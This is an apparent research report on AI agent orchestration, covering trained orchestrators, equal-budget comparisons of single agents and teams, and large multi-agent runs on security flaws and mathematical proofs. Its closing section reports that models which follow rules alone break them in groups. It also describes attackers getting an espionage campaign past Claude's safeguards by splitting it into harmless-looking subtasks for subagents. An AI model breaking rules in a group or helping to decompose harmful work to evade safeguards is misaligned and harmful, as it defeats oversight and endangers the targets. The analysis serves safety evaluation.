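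Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the model decides whether to divide a task, how many subagents to create and what each should do. According to the launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the mode can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and the subagents have no predefined roles.

Moonshot trained this skill with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. It trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed. Otherwise, when a group failed, the training process could not have told whether the orchestrator had planned badly or a subagent had worked badly. To save computing power, Moonshot began with small models as subagents and switched to larger ones later. The reward had three parts:

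reward = λ₁ × (subagents started) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Moonshot included the first part because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself, a problem the company calls serial collapse. But a model rewarded for starting subagents can learn to start many of them for no reason, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second part discourages this by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end it rewarded only the quality of the result. The training prompts never told the model to work in parallel.

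The other incentive came from the way Moonshot limited the length of a run. Instead of counting every step that every agent takes, it counts *critical steps*, those on the longest path through the job:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents, which need 8, 10, 12 and 20 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The agents take 52 steps in total, but only the orchestrator's two and the slowest subagent's 20 are critical, which makes 22. If the orchestrator divides the same work more evenly, so that no subagent needs more than 13 steps, the critical count falls to 15. Adding a fifth subagent does not lower the count unless it shortens the longest branch. Dividing the work lowers the count when it makes the job faster, regardless of how many tokens the shorter branches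 use.

Other companies reveal less about their training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the public evidence up to May 2026 and found that Kimi was the clearest case of a trained orchestrator. By then its next version, K2.6, could use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding products run parallel agents but had not disclosed whether they trained the models to coordinate. Zhang also found no published method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop, although Anthropic's experience with shared state suggests that this is one of the harder decisions.

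With training like Moonshot's, the model itself makes some of the orchestration decisions that developers once wrote into the scaffold. The scaffold still has to provide a tool for starting subagents and somewhere for them to run. Moonshot published K2.5's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets this ability too.

Recent benchmarks treat delegation as a skill of the model. *SwarmBench* (2026) gives every model the same simple scaffold and bars the main agent from using tools or answering the question itself, so it can only delegate. Ren and colleagues also found large differences between models in the same simulation. When they increased the number of subtasks from 500 to 1,000, the share of the information agents needed from each other that Claude Opus 4.8's plans passed on fell from 98% to 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans still passed on all of it. The software was identical, so the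 difference must have come from the models.

Agents based on the same model can also have different weights. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), three agents bid for control of a web-research session. One searches, one opens pages and one finds text within them. Each is a version of the same small model trained separately for its role, so the group has three sets of weights.

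Moonshot trained K2.5 to use subagents, so a tester who blocks the subagent tool measures the model without one of its trained skills. If the tester instead adds an elaborate hand-written scaffold, the score may reflect the tester's skill at orchestration more than the model's.

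## Does orchestration help when a single agent gets the same budget?

A single agent with the same budget as a team matches or beats it on most of the tasks researchers have tried. But teams do far better on some tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and they can help a model succeed at a task it is able to do but approaches badly. The answer also depends on whether researchers equalise thinking tokens, model calls or money.

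### Gains when the team can spend more

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025. It reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 30% to 57% would be a gain of about that size. In one task, the agents had to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team divided the job among subagents and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

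The team of agents also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* reports that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

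This result shows that a team is a practical way to use a lot of tokens, but not that a single agent would have used them less well. In 2025 a single agent might have done worse, because a long search could overflow its context window. Today's larger windows make that less of a limit, so the result is weak evidence of what orchestration adds now.

Anthropic's later system cards come closer to a fair comparison. In the card for Claude Opus 5, a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp. That score is comparable only with the card's own single-agent runs, one of which had the team's combined token limit. The teams' main gain was speed. Anthropic reported a similar result in the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, where teams were faster than a single agent on ProgramBench but did no better.

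### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of thinking tokens (the text a model writes while it reasons), not counting the prompt or the final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had no tools and answered multi-hop questions, in which each step needs the result of an earlier one. For example, to name the mayor of the city where a bridge's designer was born, a model has to identify the designer, then the city, then the mayor. All the questions from MuSiQue, one of the two question sets, had four steps.

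The single agent could use the whole budget in one attempt. Five kinds of team had to share the same amount:

- In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, a worker takes each step and passes on the result, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- In the subtask team, workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- In the role team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all receive the whole question.
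- In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows the accuracy of the single agent and the three strongest kinds of team, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Role team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
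| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

Teams beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent has the highest average, although at 10,000 tokens its lead over the role team is only 0.3 points. The title's claim that single agents "outperform" is therefore well supported against the sequential team, but at large budgets the better team designs roughly tie with the single agent.

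The single agent also did this with fewer tokens, which was possible because the budget was only an upper limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone used about 220 to 290 tokens on average, depending on whether it and the team got the question right. The sequential team used about 480 to 570.

Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, scoring 47.0% at 5,000 tokens against 41.9% for the single agent. But when Tran and Kiela added an instruction telling a single agent to list the ambiguities in the question and weigh several interpretations before answering, it reached 45.5%. Much of the gain from debate may have come from getting the model to think for longer.

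The single agent and the team often failed on different questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly in both arrangements, 124 only when working alone and 72 only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question, which sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent had missed and sometimes led it away from the right one. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would have got 39% right, compared with 33% for the single agent, but this would have used both budgets.

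### Why a message can't beat the full context, in theory

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages that one agent in a team passes to the next. M is made from C, so a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, applies:

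I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from.

The same holds for errors. Suppose the second agent turns the message into an answer using a rule that is wrong 30% of the time. A single agent with the full context could write itself the same message and apply the same rule, so it would also be wrong 30% of the time. The best possible single agent is therefore never worse than the best possible team, and it may do better because it can use the full context to choose its rule.

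The argument for orchestration depends on the fact that real models don't make the best possible use of their context. If an agent overlooks a line in a 200-page file, a one-sentence summary from another agent may help it more than the file does, even though the file contains everything in the summary.

To test whether teams win when the context is crowded, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3-30B's input text and kept the budget at 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team. At 50% the two were close, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. However, when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent kept its lead throughout. A long job fills an agent's context window with irrelevant text far more often than with random words, so the experiment gives the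 idea only weak support.

### Equal numbers of calls

*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) seems to find the opposite. The researchers tested seven models on 1,514 questions whose answers lay in files, databases, documents and web pages. The single agent had all the tools it needed. In the orchestrated version, a planner without tools split up the question, specialists searched the files, databases or web, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back. Both versions were limited to 300 steps and 600 model calls per task.

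Orchestration raised the average score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, from 21% to 58%. The orchestrated team also made 4 to 16 times as many calls as the single agent, so Sourati and colleagues added two controls on three of the benchmarks. In the first, the software rejected every answer until the single agent had taken at least one action. The second also required the agent to make as many calls as the team had made on the same task before its answer was accepted.

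| Benchmark | Single agent | Must act once | Must match the team's calls | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench (collections of data files) | 22% | 40% | 38% | 73% |
| HybridDeepResearch (database and web) | 8% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| FDABench (multiple choice) | 3% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

The controls closed at most 37% of the gap. In the transcripts, the forced agent typically took one action and then repeated an answer until it had used up its calls. In 50 to 86% of runs, it had first given that answer before looking at any data. The forced agent also cost only 33 to 62% as much as the team, so the second control equalised the number of calls but not the money spent or the work done.

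GPT-5.5 did poorly because it often didn't check the data. It answered 54% of the tasks without using a tool, although it had been instructed to compute answers from the data. On tasks where it used a tool in some attempts but not others, it was more than twice as accurate when it used one. In the team, the planner asked for specific evidence and the specialists had to return some, while the controls only enforced a number of tool calls. A single agent whose software rejected answers without a source might have closed more of the gap, but Sourati and colleagues didn't test one.

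GPT-5.4, the model before GPT-5.5, had a milder form of the same habit. By default it doesn't reason before it answers. When Sourati and colleagues switched reasoning on, its accuracy as a single agent rose from 37% to 72% on KramaBench and from 8% to 43% on HybridDeepResearch. Without reasoning, its best scores in any arrangement, including teams, were 63% and 23%. Reasoning cost about as much as orchestration, so for the same money GPT-5.4 did better as a single agent with reasoning than as a team without it. More reasoning hardly changed GPT-5.5, which still answered without looking on most tasks.

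For the three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, orchestration lowered accuracy by 5 points on average and cost 1.7 times as much. These models already investigated thoroughly alone. The team's verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers, and the final answers expressed less doubt.

Astra's verifier could also be too strict. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, Astra answered correctly in four calls. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that nobody could determine the answer.

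### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both studies, a single agent does as well as a team or better when the model is strong. The results differ for GPT-5.5, and the data processing inequality explains why. It compares two ways of using information that is already in the context. On Tran and Kiela's questions, which involved no tools, every agent started with the same material. On the data tasks, agents had to fetch the material, and GPT-5.5 often didn't. The team had more information in its context than the single agent, so the inequality doesn't apply there.

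The budgets also measure different things. A limit on thinking tokens lets an agent stop when it has finished, so a single agent can succeed using few tokens. An agent that must make a minimum number of calls has to continue, but it can fill the calls with repetition. Neither rule ensures that two arrangements do the same amount of useful work, which testers cannot measure directly.

The right score to use for GPT-5.5 depends on what an autonomy test is meant to measure. The higher score is the better estimate of what the weights can do, because the team used no other model, while 21% is the right figure for what one instance does working alone on a task. The same question arises to a lesser extent in METR's scaffold comparison, where GPT-5 probably did somewhat better with a committee of instances than alone.

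### The same budget on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four team designs across different kinds of work, using nine models and six benchmarks. They gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total number of reasoning tokens. The best models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and the relative change for the best and worst team designs.

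| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

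The change averaged −0.3% over all benchmarks and team designs, but that average combines a very large gain and a very large loss. To judge a merger, one finance agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The orchestrator could then combine their findings. A single agent did these tasks one after another and ran out of budget before it had researched widely enough. The crafting game PlanCraft can't be divided this way because each move depends on the state left by the previous one.

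The task mattered more than the design. Every multi-agent design beat the single agent on the finance benchmark and lost to it on PlanCraft. Of these designs, independent agents that never communicated did worst on five of the six benchmarks. They beat the designs that exchanged messages only on Terminal-Bench.

Kim and colleagues calculated coordination overhead from the number of reasoning turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team under an orchestrator about 28, and a team that combined an orchestrator with direct messages about 44. All had the same budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, so larger teams had much shorter turns. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little budget left to reason well.

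The ceiling of three or four agents probably depends on the size of the token budget, so it may not carry over to long autonomy tests. METR allows 8 million tokens or more for a run, though it counts all the text and not only the reasoning. If a status report takes 300 tokens, it uses about 6% of a 4,800-token budget but a negligible part of one in the millions. The contrast between finance and crafting is more likely to carry over, because a larger budget doesn't make dependent steps independent.

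The two benchmarks most like METR's tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, also have the weakest data. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks from each for every combination of model and design, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Changes of 2% on these benchmarks are too small to detect, though the larger losses are more credible because they are averages over eight models. Kim and colleagues also used the same prompts for every model, so a developer that tuned a team to its own model might do better.

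### A planner and an executor

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a simple team of two. In the team, a planner explored the system and wrote a plan, and an executor carried it out. Both used the same model and tools as the single agent. The researchers, who work at the software company ServiceNow, set the agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow's own product for IT support, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for business records such as orders and invoices.

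With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team completed 74.8% of the tasks and the single agent 72.7%, but the team cost 43% more per task. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the team scored 78.8% and the single agent 78.7%, and the team again cost more. The comparison doesn't give the team and the single agent the same budget, and the 2-point gain for Sonnet is little larger than the margin of error for a benchmark of this size. The comparison also covers only two models, so it provides little evidence that weaker models benefit more from working in a team.

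Sonnet's gain came mainly from ERPNext, where the team raised its success rate from 67.6% to 74.4%. More than half of the ERPNext tasks on which the team improved were hard tasks, which chain several records together. For example, an invoice may have to refer to an order that the agent must create first. The planner inspected the records' definitions before anyone changed the records, so it could notice, for instance, that a field's label contradicted its internal name. Opus seems to have done this kind of planning without a separate agent. On GitLab, where the tasks were simpler, the team lowered Opus's score from 80.2% to 76.1%.

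A single agent could get most of the ERPNext gain for less money. When Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet the platform's documentation, it completed 72.3% of the tasks at $0.47 each, against $0.68 for the team. When they let it keep notes from one task to the next, its success rate rose by 5.3 points and its cost fell to $0.35. The planner probably helped mainly by supplying knowledge of an unfamiliar system, which an agent can also get in other ways. On the ServiceNow platform, however, documentation lowered Sonnet's score by 6 points, because the agent spent much of its effort reading pages written for human users.

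### What predicts a gain

Whether a task can be divided is the best guide to whether orchestration will help. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score based on how hard it was and how much its steps depended on one another. Compared with a single agent, teams did up to 81% better on the finance benchmark and up to 70% worse on PlanCraft, although the two had nearly the same score (0.41 and 0.42). A tester can often judge beforehand whether one part of a job can start before another has finished. This is possible with the shop's 60 branches, which each have their own order format, but not with a single date conversion.

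In the experiments of Sourati and colleagues, the strongest models scored 6 to 12 points lower with orchestration on tasks that linked a database with documents and a web search. The right web search may depend on what the database contained, so these tasks may be harder to divide among specialists, one per source, than they look. Orchestration did not lower the same models' scores on tasks that stayed within files or a single database.

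The second predictor is how well a single agent does alone. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a success rate of about 45%, above which extra agents tend to do harm. Their evidence is shaky, because the statistical term behind the claim was no longer significant once they allowed for having only six benchmarks, and they call it a directional pattern. But Sourati and colleagues found the same threshold in separate data. Orchestration lowered accuracy in 13 of the 17 model-benchmark pairs where the single agent scored above 45%, and raised it in 17 of the 18 pairs at or below 45%.

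Arithmetic explains part of this, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points but lose up to 80. The rule has exceptions. The best team design gained 6% on WorkBench, where the single agent succeeded on 63% of tasks, but almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent succeeded on 34%.

How much orchestration helps depends as much on why the single agent fails as on how often it fails. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar single-agent scores on the data tasks, 21% and 25%, but orchestration added 35 points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini. Gemini was already looking at the data, but it repeated itself and gave up, and adding specialists mostly produced more of the same. GPT-5.5, the newer of the two, answered without looking at the data more often than GPT-5.4 did, so a tester can't assume that a more recent model no longer needs a team.

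Context overload, the third predictor, has the least direct support. If a crowded context were the main reason to use a team, orchestration should help most on long tasks. Sourati and colleagues found that it helped less on the longest third of their tasks than on the rest, and for the models that gained most from it, the gain was 7 points smaller. They also had a single agent replace its history with a short working memory after every step. This kept the prompts small but changed accuracy by at most two points on average, and it raised the cost because the agent had to keep rewriting its memory.

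These tasks may be too short to answer the question. Most of Bechard and colleagues' tasks need only a handful of requests to the platform, and Kim and colleagues' agents had a few thousand reasoning tokens each. An agent working on a task that would take a person several days will fill its context window many times. METR's February comparison comes closest to an equal-budget test on longer tasks. Opus 4.5 could start subagents in Claude Code, but it did no better there than in a plain loop with the same number of tokens.

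## What have teams of ten to a thousand agents achieved?

In 2026, teams of agents found hundreds of security flaws, rebuilt a database program and settled a famous open problem in mathematics. Their developers rarely gave a single agent the same job for comparison, so it is hard to tell what the extra copies contributed. A team *reaches further* than one copy if it completes a task that the copy would fail however long it worked, and only *finishes sooner* if the copy would eventually complete the task too.

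A team of agents raises the time horizon if it completes tasks that a single agent can't, but usually not if it only finishes the same tasks sooner. To tell which has happened, a developer would have to compare the team with one copy that has the team's whole token budget and enough time to use it. Running the same number of copies with no way to communicate would then show how much of any gain came from teamwork and how much from running more copies.

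### A search for security flaws

The run that came closest to having such a control was a 45-agent search for security flaws in open-source projects, reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. For comparison, Anthropic pointed independent agents at different sections of the code, and they found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. At face value, the team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000.

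Much of this advantage comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere, leaving about 133 in the core code. Dividing all of the team's tokens by those 133 gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the core code. The team could search wherever flaws were easiest to find, but Anthropic could have given independent agents the same freedom.

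The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. The team's agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search. The choice of model probably mattered a lot too, since a coordinated team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

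Nothing here suggests that the team found anything that one copy could not have found. An agent can mostly look for one flaw without knowing about the others, so METR would count the search as a short task done many times. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would produce 27 million tokens in about three days.

### A game and a database

In Anthropic's other large experiment, the parts of the work depended on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each group shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the common version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone then has to merge.

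Anthropic tried five of its models with three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams they should form, such as core programming and play testing, and the third made one agent chief executive. The results varied little with the prompt but greatly with the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

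Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Anthropic measured file sharing with a code-sharing score, roughly the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their pull requests.

All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, their interfaces were inscrutable, and they were very hard to learn. A group of 80 had 960 agent-hours, so a lack of effort was not the problem. Anthropic thinks this is because its models have poor taste in this area and need a lot of human direction, which more copies can't provide. Since the smallest group had ten agents, the experiment can't show whether one copy would have done better. But the newer models merged far more code than the older ones without producing a good game, so the amount of merged code is a poor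 measure of a team's achievement.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had more success with a program that has a detailed specification. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) describes how the company had agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust from SQLite's documentation alone. Planner agents split the goal into tasks for worker agents, which write the code and usually run on faster and cheaper models. Lin suspects that keeping coding detail out of the planners' context does more than parallel work to let the team grow.

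Cursor compared this design with its older one on held-out database tests, using the same models and time budget for both. The new design did better with every choice of models. With Grok 4.5, it passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while the old design went so far off course that Cursor paused it before its second hour.

The new system peaks at about 1,000 recorded changes a second, whereas a Cursor team building a web browser earlier in the year peaked at about 1,000 an hour. The higher rate required new version-control software, which tracks changes to code. Lin also describes a failure called split-brain design, in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same feature in different ways.

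This is a vendor's account of its own product. It compares one team with another, so it supports a claim about coordination but doesn't show that one copy would have failed. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, which would make the job easier than writing a new database. The result still matters for elicitation because a tester who ran Grok 4.5 in the old design would have recorded a failure, while the same weights passed four-fifths of the tests in the new design.

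Cursor also compared runs where one model did everything with runs where an expensive model planned and a cheap one did the work. The quality was similar, but the costs varied enormously. The strongest model may therefore be needed only for planning, which would make large teams affordable to more people.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and mathematicians expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to formalise a proof of the theorem since 2024.

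Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished formalizing the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The agents ran on an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and used about six billion output tokens. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In the first attempts, which failed, the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform that solved the problem. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can find an unproved statement that is ready for work. Each statement also has its own file, separate from its proof, so many agents can work without editing the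 same text.

Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, one agent drops its planned proof of a step on the third day after another agent points out a mistake. So a copy with the same weights can catch errors, at least where the claims are precise. Staff occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

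The run of 1,000 agents followed in November. Zhang, Peng and colleagues used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, with one lead agent and 999 helpers, and gave them general-purpose tools instead of Prove2Me. The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the August team, and its proof was one-seventh as long. At the price of $40 per million output tokens in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the output would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

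Much of the work of scaling up was ordinary engineering. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore had its own small virtual machine. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a database that could handle writes from all of them at once.

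No researcher steered the team, but Anthropic gave it a lot of help at the start. It supplied 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way), the definitions they use, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route. Because the milestones were supplied, part of the planning was done in advance. The team also received 47 lemmas, or smaller results, that the August run had already proved. During the run, the software reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going, which probably helped, because agents often give up too early.

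The November team was about nine times faster, but not only because of its size. It also used a newer model and had a list of milestones and a stock of finished lemmas. Zhang, Peng and colleagues call the run a "toy experiment". The failed attempts before August are a more useful comparison, because they show that dozens of agents could not manage this project until they had a reliable way to keep track of it. By November a stronger model could do the tracking with an ordinary database, though the milestones had made the job easier.

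Formalising a proof is also different from finding one. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" and reports that Buzzard stresses that the result is not new mathematics. One copy might be able to work through the theorems in order, since Lean checks each proof and the copy would not have to remember the accepted ones in full. But two billion tokens would fill a million-token context window 2,000 times, and nobody has tested whether one copy could keep the project coherent for that long.

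The opening lines of Anthropic's launch announcement list the formalisation "in 30 hours" among the things that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did in testing. The work took 1,000 copies, but a reader could easily think one model did it in 30 hours.

### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's September run was ten times larger, and its agents worked on an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The agents proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

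OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had "on the order of 10,000" agents working at the same time. That figure excludes the other groups, which varied in size. The proof came about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents did most of their work without consulting one another. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

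Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI, its staff directed the work by giving different groups different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that smooth flows never break down and others that they can. Staff also gave the system some easier problems. On one, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that a breakdown can occur in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.

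This success persuaded the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result into the agents' prompts. They replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others, including the group that found the proof.

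An orchestrator's job includes choosing the target, moving workers and passing on findings. In the November Fermat run an agent did this job, whereas at OpenAI people did much of it. OpenAI's agents produced the mathematics, but in an autonomy test the proof would count as the joint work of the agents and the people managing them.

The agents may also have had indirect help. OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later linked the rumour to work on the Euler equations by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

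OpenAI does not report trying a single agent, or a team whose agents could not communicate. The Euler result is a reason not to assume that the proof needed 10,000 agents. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would be 880,000. Nobody knows whether a team of a hundred would have solved Navier–Stokes in a few more weeks.

### How long would one copy take?

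The table uses the token counts to estimate roughly how long one copy would need to write as much text as each team did. The estimate is for a copy that writes 100 tokens a second nonstop, and it leaves out the time that tools take.

| Run | Agents | Time taken | Output tokens | Writing time for one copy | What the developer compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | 45 | not given | 27 million | 3 days | Independent agents with fewer tokens and less code to search |
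| Fermat, August | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | 1.9 years | Failed attempts without Prove2Me |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | 7.6 months | The August run, with an older model |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 41 years | Nothing |

One copy would probably need fewer tokens than a team, because it would not repeat other copies' work or write them messages. But it might drift off task or forget what it had tried, which the table can't account for.

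For the security search, the team almost certainly just finished sooner than one copy would have. For Fermat, one copy might succeed eventually, but it would fail a test that lasted a few days. For Navier–Stokes, the distinction between speed and ability doesn't matter in practice, because nobody will run one copy for 41 years. To anyone who wants the proof within a week, a team that can deliver it can do something one copy can't.

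A developer has the resources to run a different control, with the same model and total budget but agents that can't exchange messages. A smaller study made a similar comparison. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents matched the success rate of four times as many independent ones. The team also reliably solved a task that no single agent could. This is direct evidence that communication can make a team more capable, although the researchers caution that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

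The large runs fit that pattern. In the Fermat runs, every agent could use Lean to check whether a proof was correct, and both teams succeeded. The game builders had no such check and produced unplayable games even with up to 960 agent-hours of work.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large teams will increase AI capabilities dramatically. The 2026 runs can't settle this, because the most impressive results came from new models as well as large teams. OpenAI says its model was "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and that this was one reason it tried the Millennium problems. Running an older model in the same 10,000-agent system would show how much of the achievement came from the new model.

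## Does one copy's behaviour in a test predict how a group behaves?

One copy's behaviour in a test often doesn't predict how a group behaves. In several experiments from 2026, models that followed a rule when they worked alone broke it in a group, and groups failed at problems that one copy could solve if it had all the facts. A test of one copy can predict the group's behaviour only if the property it measures is one that a group has when each of its members does.

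A property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. For example, if no agent on the shop's job has permission to change files, the group can't change them either. However, suppose one subagent can read customers' addresses but not send anything out, and another can post to the shop's public website but not read customer records. Together they can publish an address, though neither can alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that when a forbidden goal requires several abilities at once, two agents that can't reach it separately may reach it by combining their abilities.

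A group of copies may also carry out harmful work that a single copy would refuse. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that got an espionage campaign past Anthropic's safeguards by having Claude split it into harmless-looking subtasks for Claude subagents.

### Cheating spreads

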